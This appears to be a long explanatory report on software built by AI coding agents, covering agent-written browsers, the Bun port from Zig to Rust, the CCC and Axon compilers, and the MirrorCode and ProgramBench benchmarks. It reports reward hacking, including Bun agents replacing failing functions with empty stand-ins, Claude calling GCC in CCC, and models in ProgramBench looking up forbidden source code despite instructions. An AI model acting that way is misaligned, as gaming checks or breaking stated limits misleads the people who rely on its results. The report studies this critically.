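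The developer used a single Codex agent running GPT-5.2, the model also used to build FastRender. A typical prompt contained a screenshot of a website in Firefox with JavaScript turned off. The agent had to work out which features its browser lacked, add them one at a time and write regression tests. Firefox served as the reference for correct rendering, and a person chose each page and looked at the result. The three days of work used about €19 of a flat-rate subscription, by the developer's estimate, though the same work would have cost more at OpenAI's per-token prices.

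Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried the new browser on the same blog that FastRender had displayed:

| | FastRender | one-agent-one-browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 2,000 at peak | One |
| Longest run or total time | About a week | Three days |
| Human role | Instructions before each run | Guidance throughout |
| Code | Over 1 million lines | About 20,000 lines |
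| JavaScript | Unfinished and switched off | None |
| Willison's blog | Mostly right, with repeated quotation marks | Mostly right, with a missing picture |
| Published conformance score | None | None |

Willison had assumed that building a browser would take a large group of agents and millions of lines of code, but the small browser changed his mind. Replying to Imustaskforhelp on Hacker News, he wrote that FastRender had looked like the first real example of thousands of agents achieving something that nobody could do another way, and he was now waiting for another example.

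The comparison shows that a readable copy of a few static pages is not evidence that a project needed thousands of agents. It also shows that line count is a poor measure of what a browser can render, since FastRender had at least 50 times as many lines for a similar picture. Lin's account is consistent with the first point, because his harness could already build a simple browser without JavaScript before he tried groups of agents. He turned to groups because he expected a complete engine to take one agent far too long.

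The comparison doesn't help answer that larger question. embedding-shapes left out JavaScript, which is among the hardest parts of a browser, and made no attempt at security. The developer also changed the number of agents, the amount of human guidance and the size of the goal all at once. The small browser might have been just as good with ten agents, or much worse without a person choosing the next page.

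Willison's blog may also make the small browser look better than it is. A Hacker News user tried other sites that work without scripts and found text scattered in odd sizes and colours, while Willison's blog and the Hacker News home page came out much better. A fair comparison would run both browsers on the same large set of pages that neither developer had used.

The developer embedding-shapes had put web standards and web-platform-tests in the repository, but told hedgehog, another Hacker News user, that the agent apparently never saw them. The developer hadn't pointed them out, and the agent's searches hadn't found them. A test suite's presence in a repository therefore doesn't show that an agent used it.

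hedgehog suggested checking each stage of the browser separately: the tree after it reads the page, the positions after layout, and finally the pixels. Some checks don't even need a right answer. If a tester makes the window slightly narrower, for example, there are limits to how far each element should move, and a larger jump suggests a bug.

### Cursor's other builds

Cursor's agents were also working on a Java language server (a program that helps code editors analyse Java), an emulator meant to run Windows 7, and a clone of Excel. Lin's announcement includes no test results for any of them.

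A commenter in embedding-shape's thread counted 160,469 runs in the Excel clone's public record of automated checks, of which 247 (0.15%) had succeeded. The commenter explained that the runs were failing because the project had exceeded its spending limit, so the success rate is not evidence about the quality of the code. It does show that the agents kept adding code for a long time without working automated checks, though they may have run tests on their own machines.

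Cursor's agents had better checks when they worked on the company's own products. In one project, they spent over three weeks moving Cursor's code from Solid to React, two tools for building web interfaces, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. Lin reports that the result passed Cursor's automated tests and early checks, but that people still had to review it carefully. In another project, an agent rewrote a video feature in Rust and made it 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code for release.

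### Later browsers with measured results

Few browsers written by agents have published conformance results. Huang and colleagues' WebGL renderer has a nearly complete score but covers only one part of a browser, and Rašić chose websites over web-platform-tests. The experiment *we (web engine)*, which aimed to find the limits of Claude, has a runner for web-platform-tests that reports passes, failures and skipped tests by folder. The runner stops any test that takes too long. It also replaces the suite's standard test script with its own, so a mistake in that script could make a test pass or fail wrongly. The plan for this work required an initial pass rate for the DOM tests but didn't set a minimum.

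In *External Conformance*, Zachary Rowitsch (2026) published test results for another browser, which was written with help from Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Rowitsch imported 2,899 CSS tests from web-platform-tests, leaving out any that needed JavaScript or outside files. The browser passed 23 of them immediately. Counting the tests already in the project, it passed 36, failed 2,877 and skipped one, for a pass rate of 1.2%.

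Rowitsch marked the 2,877 failing tests as known failures, so the project's automated checks can succeed even though the browser fails almost 99% of the tests. This is a sensible way to catch regressions, because a new failure among the 36 passing tests will stand out.

The imported tests are reftests. Each one has the browser draw two pages that should look the same, one using a CSS feature and the other producing the same picture by simpler means. The tests don't need a stored reference picture, and small differences in fonts between computers don't matter. But a browser that drew nothing would pass most of them, because two blank pages match.

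## Porting Bun to Rust against its own test suite

Bun, which people now download more than 22 million times a month, was already a complete program that passed its tests when Sumner had agents port it from Zig to Rust in May 2026, whereas the browser projects began with very little that worked. If a test failed in the Rust version, the agents could usually assume they had made a translation error and read the Zig code to find it.

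Bun's suite also grew along with Bun, so it mostly contains tests that Bun already passes. Bun's developers want it to replace Node.js, the most widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and they add Node's tests to their suite once Bun passes them. In August, Bun passed 97% of Node's tests for web servers and file access, according to the *Bun 1.4* release notes (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). A score of 100% on Bun's own suite therefore means that the Rust version does what the Zig version did, which may not be everything Node does.

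Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and makes Claude, the model that did the port. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and the company said it bought Bun because of Claude Code's growth. Most of the figures below come from Sumner, whose employer benefits if the port looks like a success.

### The bugs behind the port

A garbage collector frees Bun's JavaScript objects automatically, but in its Zig code, programmers have to free memory themselves, usually with a "defer" statement at each place they use the memory. The program leaks memory if they forget, and it can crash or corrupt its data if they free something twice or use it after freeing it.

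Sumner lists 13 bugs that his team fixed in Bun 1.3.14, the last Zig version, and most were of these kinds. In one, every call to a function for encrypted connections leaked about 6.5 kilobytes of memory, or 6.5 gigabytes over a million calls.

Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses memory after freeing it, and its Drop feature automatically cleans up a value when the program no longer needs it. Sumner had planned to enforce stricter habits in Zig instead, because he thought a port would take a small team a year. He tried the port as a one-week experiment and did not expect it to work.

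### From Zig files to a passing suite

The times below are mostly estimates from Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter article based on Sumner's account:

1. **Porting guide (3 hours).** Sumner discussed with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote down the rules in about 600 lines. One rule banned Rust's popular libraries for running tasks concurrently, because Bun has its own system for that. Agents then worked out how long each field of each data structure had to stay in memory.
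2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files, and Sumner used the results to test the process.
3. **Translation (2 days).** Agents translated all 1,448 files without compiling them.
4. **Compiler errors (12 hours).** Agents fixed the errors one package at a time.
5. **Basic commands.** They got Bun to print its version number, and then to run a single test file.
6. **Full suite (5 days).** They fixed failures on Sumner's rented machine, then on the servers that test Bun on each platform.
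7. **Cleanup.** They removed duplicate code and reduced the use of unsafe Rust, some of it while they were still fixing tests.

The agents wrote most of the code on the first day, 4 May. The commits charted in Sumner's post add up to almost 800,000 new lines that day. None of this code worked yet, and the agents spent most of the next ten days getting it to compile and pass the tests.

Before the agents could fix most of the compiler errors, they had to reorganise the code. The Zig code compiled as one unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow two packages to depend on each other, so agents had to move code around to remove circular dependencies. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. According to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's reading of the commit history, an agent wrote a program to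 map the dependencies. The agents then compiled the packages from the bottom up, starting with the one that allocates memory. Like CCC's failing tests, the errors gave many agents separate work.

In the local test runs, agents took about 100 test files at a time. Some tests use up every available network connection or write gigabytes to disk, so Sumner limited each group's memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

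When the tests first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files had at least one failure. Two days later 23 files were failing, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux.

### Reviewers and corrections

Sumner assigned at least two reviewers to each agent that wrote code. The reviewers were also Claude, but worked in separate sessions. They received the change without the first agent's reasoning and had to find ways it was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections.

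In one case, a reviewer found a bug in the code that closes a pipe, a channel for passing data to another program. A C library called libuv closes pipes after a delay and uses the pipe's memory until it has finished. The new Rust code called libuv to close the pipe, but Drop then freed the memory immediately. Libuv would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, even though this was the kind of bug Sumner hoped Rust would prevent. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the memory and left that to libuv.

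At the peak, four groups of 16 agents worked at once, each group in its own copy of the repository. In an early attempt, agents shared a copy and ran Git commands that set aside or deleted each other's unfinished work. Sumner stopped them after about two minutes and banned those commands.

When Sumner asked the agents to get every package to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and some wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

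Sumner's general rule was to change the agents' instructions instead of repairing their code by hand. The commit history is consistent with this, since *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* found that only 88 of 6,755 commits came from his own computer, which it identified by time zone. It treats all 88 as human decisions, but an agent could have written some of that code on his computer, and Sumner's many changes to the instructions would not appear as commits.

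### Why the published figures differ

Sumner and the press gave several different figures for the port, most of which are compatible:

| Figures | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 535,496 and about 700,000 lines of Zig | The first excludes comments; the second probably includes them |
| 960,000 and about 1,009,000 lines | The first is from a May news report; the second counts every line the change added |
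| 6 and 11 days | Six days to pass nearly all tests on one kind of Linux; 11 to merge the port |
| 99.8% and 100% | The first is for one kind of Linux on 9 May; the second is for all platforms at the merge |
| 6,502 and 6,778 commits | The difference is 276, the number of merges in the history |

The figure of 960,000 lines probably describes the new Rust code, since it is too large to be the size of the old program. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counted 982,554 lines of Rust and 710,139 of Zig at the merge. By that count, the port made the code about 38% longer. Comparing a million lines with 535,496 instead suggests that the code nearly doubled in length.

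devtake, a news site, reported in May that the 99.8% covered only Linux on ordinary x86 processors with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. If the figure counts individual tests, about 120 were still failing. Sumner posted it on 9 May, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*. Only four days earlier, he had told critics there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", as heise's *AI Porting* reported.

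On 23 May, Sumner (2026) was still describing the port as a six-day rewrite. Eleven days is fairer because it includes the work on other platforms, but it covers only the time to the merge. Bun's developers spent another three months on the code before they released a stable version.

The $165,000 price covers model use up to the merge, at the rates Anthropic charges customers. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower, as Gergely points out. The agents produced 690 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or about 680 for each line added. A line of code usually takes around ten tokens, so nearly all the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and code that agents later replaced. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the same work.

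### Whether the tests changed

Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and says he personally checked that the tests were running. He presumably means that they skipped no tests that the Zig version ran on the same platform, since about 3,300 fewer tests run on Windows than on Debian Linux.

He doesn't say that every test stayed the same. The commit history includes eight commits on branches meant to stabilise flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail with the same code. An agent can stabilise a test by fixing a bug in the program or by making the test less strict, and the branch names don't show which happened.

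One test failed because the Rust parser used less memory for each level of nesting than the original did. The test expects an error from 25,000 nested TOML tables, but the Rust parser read the whole file. To reach 100%, somebody had to change the test or make the parser reject a file it could read. Sumner doesn't say which they did.

### Kelley's objection

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, replied to Sumner the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He points out that Sumner trusted the test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of new code, although the same suite had missed all the bugs Sumner complained about in the Zig version.

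Kelley is right that a test suite that missed memory bugs in one language can miss them in another. But porting a program requires less of its tests than finding bugs does. Sumner mainly needed evidence that the new program behaved like the old one, and his agents could also compare the two line by line. He relied on their reviews as well as the tests, and he read much of the code himself, though far from all of it.

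*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a reply by the developer AkitaOnRails, lists the stages of Sumner's process and praises it as serious engineering. The reply answers the charge of carelessness, but not Kelley's point about what the tests missed.

Kelley also argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, and cites TigerBeetle, a database whose developers write careful Zig. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, similarly suggests that Bun could have put the same AI-assisted effort into improving its Zig code. The port doesn't show whether they are right, because nobody spent $165,000 on agents to repair the Zig version. Sumner offers one piece of evidence that the language mattered. His team had written a Zig fix for a large memory leak but didn't merge it, partly because without Drop they couldn't be confident it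 was right.

Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether Bun was fuzzed before the port. Sumner writes that his team fuzzed Bun's functions around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Neither gives dates, so both may be right about different periods.

Kelley isn't neutral. Bun had been donating $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, the donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and he says the relationship had already broken down. Willison notes that Zig also bans contributions written by language models. Still, Kelley admits that he hadn't thought the technology was capable of such a port.

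### Unsafe code and memory leaks

Rust lets programmers mark parts of a program as unsafe, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. Bun needs some unsafe code because it calls large C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine JavaScriptCore. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Most of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library.

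About 4% of the code is in unsafe blocks, but the other 96% can still have memory errors, because a mistake in an unsafe block can damage data that safe code uses later. Tests can easily miss this, since the damage may depend on timing or on what is next to the data in memory. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports that in the week of the merge, Bun's developers patched 36 security issues that attackers could reach. It doesn't separate new mistakes from those already in the Zig code.

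Rust now applies checks to most of Bun's code that the Zig compiler didn't apply to any of it. Piirainen is therefore too harsh in thinking the amount of unsafe code suggests that the port failed to deliver the promised memory safety. Prisma, a database company and early user, thinks the port removed a class of cleanup mistakes, but that people still have to audit the unsafe code.

Sumner's measurements of memory leaks are the clearest sign of improvement. His team used Bun to package the same 60-file project 2,000 times without restarting Bun. The Zig version leaked about 3 megabytes each time and ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory, while the Rust version levelled off at around 600. Rust doesn't prevent leaks by itself, and the team had also improved its tool for finding them, so the language doesn't account for all of the improvement.

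By July, Bun's developers had fixed 128 bugs that they could reproduce in the last Zig version, ranging from leaks and crashes to help text in the wrong colour. The announcement of version 1.4 gives a figure of over 2,900 issues, but that covers all the work since version 1.3, not just the port.

### Speed, size and compile time

| Measure | Zig version (1.3.14) | Rust version (1.4) |
|---|---|---|
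| Requests per second, Bun's own web server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Time to build a site with Next.js, a web framework | 13.62 s | 13.03 s |
| Program size, Linux x64 | 88.5 MB | 77.0 MB |
| Program size, macOS arm64 | 60.2 MB | 61.2 MB |

Sumner found that the Rust version was 2% to 5% faster and attributes this to an optimisation that works across C, C++ and Rust code when the program is linked. Kelley replies that Zig had supported this optimisation for as long as Bun had existed. If so, Bun may not have needed the port to get the improvement.

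Kelley also objects that the reduction in size had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's account partly supports this, because he attributes much of the reduction to later work such as merging identical functions and removing unused language data. The port alone cut 6.8 megabytes on Linux, but Sumner says that was because the old code overused a Zig feature that runs code during compilation, something Kelley's team had warned him about for years.

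Version 1.4 brought bigger gains, including 13% to 48% lower memory use for web servers. For this version, Jarred and colleagues mainly describe a new memory allocator and less frequent garbage collection, changes the developers could presumably have made in Zig too.

Sumner's post leaves out compile time, which matters to developers who rebuild the program many times a day. Kelley reports that the Zig compiler, a program of about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to compile from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small edit, and he asks for Bun's figures. Sumner had said in May, without giving times, that the Rust version took about as long to compile as the Zig version did with Bun's own modified, faster Zig compiler.

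Maintainability is even harder to measure. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, and anyone who understood a Zig function should recognise its Rust translation. Prisma's developers found the Rust code easier to contribute to. But Kelley had described Bun's Zig code as "Hacks on top of hacks," and the translation preserved whatever was wrong with the old design.

### What the suite missed

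Sumner counted 19 regressions by 8 July, all since fixed, which the port had introduced without failing a test. He describes four:

- **A missing step.** In Zig, a check called "assert" still runs the code inside it in a finished build. The similar-looking "debug_assert!" in Rust disappears from finished builds, and the code inside it disappears too. Here, that code added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a page while a developer edits it. Updates worked in builds for debugging but failed for some React projects in finished ones.
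- **A stray byte.** Some text files store characters in pairs of bytes. If a file had an extra byte at the end, the Zig version ignored it, but the Rust version crashed.
- **A placeholder.** Bun keeps long file names in blocks of 2,048. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase should replace it, and nobody did. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.
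- **An extra letter.** Bun marks coloured text with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig version processed the codes before inserting a package name, and the Rust version did so afterwards. One command therefore printed "oxfmtr" for a package called oxfmt.

The placeholder also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code, which would have written just past the end of the list when it was full. The agents copied this mistake into Rust. With a limit of 8.4 million names, hardly anyone would have filled the list. The Rust version stopped with an error. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version would have kept running and might have corrupted its memory, because Bun's developers had turned off Zig's checks for such writes. A port like this one can therefore crash more often than the original without having more bugs.

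A test for the placeholder would have needed hundreds of thousands of file names, while one for the stray byte would have needed only one unusual file. Bun's developers had no reason to write either test, because the Zig version had never failed in those ways. Regression tests check for bugs the old program had, so they can miss new ones introduced by a translation.

After the merge, the developers looked for such mistakes by fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock. By July they had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. They also kept a Claude session running to compare the new version's output with that of Node.js and the last Zig version, so they could check the port against the old program on inputs that the test suite didn't include.

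### Release and later use

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Its typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust files, which confirmed that Anthropic was shipping the Rust version to users.

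Prisma used the Rust version of Bun for a new hosting service. A Prisma engineer had seen the Zig version leak memory and fail to restore database connections after the service paused a virtual machine, and reported that the Rust version handled both situations perfectly. Prisma looked only at how Bun behaved under Prisma's own workload.

Sumner announced the public release for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August after several missed dates. Shortly before it came out, Piirainen, who had used Bun for years, complained about the delays and the growing role of agents in the project. A bot called robobun had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting. These are reasonable worries about whether people can still follow the code, but Piirainen doesn't report that the Rust version itself failed.

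Upgrading did break some programs. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log from November, describes four problems in two small projects, which the developer reproduced by running the same code on versions 1.3.14 and 1.4.4:

- A function for sending web headers, writeHeader, no longer existed.
- Reading from a paused stream returned one piece of the data instead of everything waiting.
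- Text from C libraries no longer came with its memory address.
- Bun rejected a loosely written settings file that it used to accept.

The second problem is the most dangerous, because a program can keep running with only part of its data. All four problems needed only small changes to the user's code. The developer refers readers to an official list of breaking changes, so at least some of the four were probably deliberate and not translation errors.

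*Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues in October, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port. The same release added a type checker that Bun's developers had ported from one written in Go. This port again scored 100% on the original's conformance tests.

Months of use by Claude Code's customers are better evidence of reliability than another run of the suite, because users supply inputs that no test author chose. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, argues that people undervalue the port when they point out that the agents had an old version to compare against. He is right that the result is a working program on millions of computers, but the old version was a large part of why Sumner could build it so quickly. CCC's agents had no existing C compiler written in Rust to translate.

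### Ladybird's smaller steps

Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird browser, took a more cautious approach to a port in February 2026. He used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of short instructions. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust, while Sumner's agents added an average of about 90,000 lines a day.

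Kling could also apply a stricter check. The part he ported turns a script into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine then executes, and he required the C++ and Rust versions to produce identical bytecode. He reported no regressions. With both versions available, any script can serve as a test, even if nobody wrote it as one. Much of what Bun does, such as handling network connections, depends on timing and has no single output to compare in this way.

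## Whether agents gamed the tests or recalled existing code

When Sumner told his agents to get every package of Bun to compile, some of them replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This removed the compiler errors, but the functions no longer did anything. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the check that measures success without doing the work it was meant to measure. Sumner's tests would probably have exposed the stand-ins later, but when an agent games the last check in a project, there is no later test to expose it.

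A program can also reach a high pass rate without gaming the tests and still perform badly outside them, or its success may come from code that people wrote years ago.

| Possible explanation of a high pass rate | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing: the code recognises a test and returns the expected answer | A parser that looks for one exact page from the suite | Read the code; run new tests |
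| Handing over: another program does the work | A "compiler" that runs GCC | Remove the other program, or log every program that runs |
| Overfitting: honest repairs that are too narrow | A division routine that works only for small numbers | Run new tests and see how many repairs they lead to |
| Recall: the model reproduces code from its training data | A function that matches one in LLVM line by line | Compare the code with public code; try a program that nobody has published |

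New tests don't always show which of these happened. A program with special cases and an overfitted one both fail on new inputs, so somebody has to read the code to see which it is. Stenström did this with JustHTML and found conditions that mirrored the test data. A program that calls GCC or contains recalled code may pass every new test.

When agents special-case or overfit to the tests, the pass rate overstates how correct the program is. Recalling existing code doesn't have this effect, and recalled code may even be unusually reliable, because its original developers spent years fixing it. But recall weakens any claim that agents could write a program unlike those in their models' training data.

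### CCC's call to GCC

Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86, he writes, "Claude simply cheats here" by calling GCC. CCC could generate this code correctly, but its output was too large for Linux, so GCC was used to produce a smaller version.

CCC clearly hands work over to GCC here, but this was disclosed. Carlini listed it among the compiler's limits, and the build option for it is openly named gcc_m16. Without that disclosure, someone who only checked whether the kernel started would not have noticed. A log of the programs that CCC starts would show whether it runs GCC or only reads GCC's header files. Removing GCC from the machine would be too crude a check, because CCC needs those header files to compile almost any program.

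Special-casing the tests can't explain most of CCC's results. Before repairs, CCC miscompiled only about one in seven of the random programs generated by Csmith, whereas a compiler that worked only on its tests would have failed on nearly all of them.

Overfitting was a more serious possibility. Regehr's list of repairs stopped at 11, whereas a hopelessly specialised compiler would have needed a new repair for each random program. This is good evidence against severe overfitting in the part of C that the random programs use. Those programs can't reveal CCC's missing error messages, which do look like a result of fitting it to its tests.

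### What "clean-room" means

Carlini calls CCC a "clean-room implementation" and says that Claude had no internet access during the project. But in the software industry, the term usually means that programmers who have never seen the original source code write a replacement from a description, so that nobody can accuse them of copying.

Claude almost certainly doesn't meet that standard. The source code of GCC, Clang and many smaller C compilers has been public for years, and language models are trained on public code. The GCC torture tests are also public, so they may have been in Claude's training data.

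Cutting off the internet still mattered, because instructions alone did not prevent cheating. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without their source code. In one experiment, the researchers gave the agents internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each attempt, and an attempt counted as cheating if most of them found a violation. By that count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%.

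Most of the violations consisted of looking up the original source code. The rates are rough because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most. But Opus 4.6 wrote CCC, so Carlini's agents might well have looked at GCC's code if he had allowed internet access.

CCC's basic mistakes with integer conversions suggest that the agents didn't simply reproduce GCC, since a faithful copy would have handled them correctly. CCC is also written in Rust, and few people have published C compilers in that language. The agents seem to have recalled how compilers are usually organised, which fits Lattner's observation that the design would look familiar to anyone who had worked on LLVM. A programmer who has studied compilers relies on similar knowledge, but seldom on the full source code of several compilers.

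### Axon

The agents that wrote Axon, another compiler, worked under human supervision and had much less to test it with than CCC's agents did. During development they checked Axon on the Livermore benchmarks, a small set of numerical programs, so overfitting was a real danger. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) used random tests to look for it.

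Unlike CCC, Axon comes with mathematical proofs. The agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its basic translation steps preserve the meaning of every program. The optimisations have no such proof, so each one must produce a certificate that sets out why the optimised program does the same as the original. A checker, which the agents proved correct, tests 31 conditions and discards the optimisation if the certificate fails, so a faulty optimisation can make Axon's output slower but not wrong.

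The proofs don't cover the parser or the code that prints assembly. They also rely on a model of the processor, and if the model is wrong about an instruction, a compiled program can misbehave despite the proofs. Rinard had agents write scripts to test each part:

- **Processor model and assembly printer.** A script made up sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, calculated their effect with the model, ran them on a real processor and compared the results.
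- **Optimisations.** A generator similar to Csmith wrote programs, and the script recorded every certificate that the checker rejected. Two variants of this test shuffled the variables in the programs or changed code without affecting what the programs did.
- **Parser.** A script printed random programs as text, had Axon read them back in and checked that nothing had changed.

Each round of tests lasted half an hour. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then fixed whatever had failed, and the next round used new inputs.

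| Part | First round | Repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | 6,760 of 8,200 sequences failed | 5 | No failures in 4,600 sequences |
| Optimisations | 21 combinations of optimisation and failed condition | 14 | No rejections in eight rounds with each of the three test types |
| Parser | All 13.77 million programs failed | 4 | No failures in about 18 million programs |

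Twenty-three repairs were enough to correct the very poor first results. Every program failed the parser test because Axon's printer declared each variable separately, while its parser expected a single declaration. Adding two lines fixed this and revealed three more defects. Rinard infers that nobody had ever tested the printer and parser together.

The largest repair to the processor model shows how a compiler that has been proved correct can still go wrong. The model compared fractional numbers by treating their stored bits as whole numbers, which works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones, so −2 counted as greater than −1. One optimisation let an unneeded value overwrite one that the program still needed. This would have caused a miscompilation in CCC, but Axon's checker rejected it.

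Rinard concludes that the agents left isolated defects in Axon but did not game the benchmarks. If they had written code that worked only for the Livermore programs, a few repairs could not have made it work for thousands of random ones. Most of the repairs also changed separate pieces of code, and Rinard found the surrounding code well structured. He saw no gaming in the repairs either, since they worked on new inputs.

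The argument is convincing for special-casing, but two of the repairs are borderline. In one, a valid optimisation was producing an incorrect certificate, and the agent made Axon skip the optimisation in such cases instead of correcting the certificate. In the other, the agent restricted an optimisation to the cases that its certificates could handle. Rinard calls these engineering decisions. They made Axon no worse, because the checker had already been discarding those optimisations, but they removed the rejections without improving the compiler.

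Axon's proofs also left its agents less room for gaming than CCC's agents had. A special case for one benchmark would still have to translate that program correctly, or the proof would fail. Agents also wrote the test scripts, so the scripts may miss the same things as the compiler. The parser test, for instance, shows only that the parser and printer agree, much like the array test that misled TinyMonOS's agent. Rinard warns that the results may not apply to larger languages or to other kinds of software.

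### Hiding tests from the start

After agents had written the compilers, Regehr and Rinard tested them with new programs. Benchmark designers can instead keep some tests hidden from the start, as in MirrorCode and ProgramBench. MirrorCode comes from the research group Epoch AI and the AI evaluator METR, and Yang and Lieret developed ProgramBench with colleagues at Meta and two universities. In both benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program. It can read the documentation and run the original any number of times, but it has no access to the source code or the internet.

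| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to rebuild | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can use | About two thirds | None |
| Hidden tests | About one third | All of them, with a median of 770 per program |
| Limits for each attempt | 10 billion tokens and 7 days (current leaderboard) | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Requirement for success | Every test passes | Every test passes, with no sign of cheating |

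Epoch AI hides a third of the MirrorCode tests so that an agent can't succeed by writing a program that looks up the answers in a table. Such a program would pass only about two thirds of the tests, which counts as a failure. An agent could also write a program that calls the original to do the work, so Epoch AI runs the finished copy where the original is not available. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

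Clark (2026) quotes the paper's results in *Import AI 466*. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt passed every test. For four more, the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests, and no attempt at the other four reached that level. The hardest program was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of any single model, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

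Solving a task requires passing every visible and hidden test, so the best attempts at those 17 programs have no gap between the two scores. The gap was also tiny for gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 "solved" it in 14 hours for $251, but according to a footnote the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which falls short of the benchmark's own standard. If a third of those tests were hidden and the failed test was one of them, the hidden pass rate was still about 99.85%.

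These are the best attempts, chosen because they did well on both groups of tests, so they are weak evidence of the gap in a typical attempt. They show that agents can work against visible tests for hours without overfitting. The gap was much bigger for kiankyars's database engine, which passed all of its agents' own tests but failed most of the tests in an outside file. One likely reason is that MirrorCode's visible and hidden tests come from the same sources, including the original programs' test suites, while kiankyars's agents could leave features they had forgotten to build out of their tests.

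ProgramBench's agents can't overfit to the tests, because they never see any. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had another agent study the original program's source code and write tests that would run as much of it as possible. They discarded tests that the original didn't pass reliably, and any that a dummy program could pass. *SpecFirst* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, reports that the tests run an average of 79.7% of each program's lines. In several of the projects, coverage is close to that of the original developers' own tests, with 82% for both in jq, a data tool, and 62% against 65% in PHP.

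In May 2026, the group tested nine models, and none of them fully rebuilt a single program. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average calls to the model | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

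Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench. The programs differ, and ProgramBench includes very large ones such as FFmpeg, but effort must be part of the explanation. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on gotree and less than $4 on an average ProgramBench task, where it stopped long before the 1,000-step limit. Agents on MirrorCode can run the visible tests and see that they haven't finished, whereas agents on ProgramBench have to notice for themselves that something is missing, and apparently they often didn't.

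Hiding all the tests therefore gives a more trustworthy score, but it removes the tests that guided the agents that built CCC, jcc and Bun. MirrorCode's mix of visible and hidden tests is closer to how a careful developer might run such a project. All nine models are older than the ones that ported Bun and wrote Rašić's browser, so the zeros reflect what models could do in the spring of 2026.

### When the hidden tests are at fault

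A rule that every test must pass is very sensitive to bad tests. Suppose one test in 1,000 depends on something an agent can't reasonably find out. A task with 770 tests then has a 54% chance of containing at least one such test, which even an excellent copy would probably fail.

Flawed tests have already damaged better-known benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it was giving up this popular set of software tasks because of faulty tests and because material from it had leaked into training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

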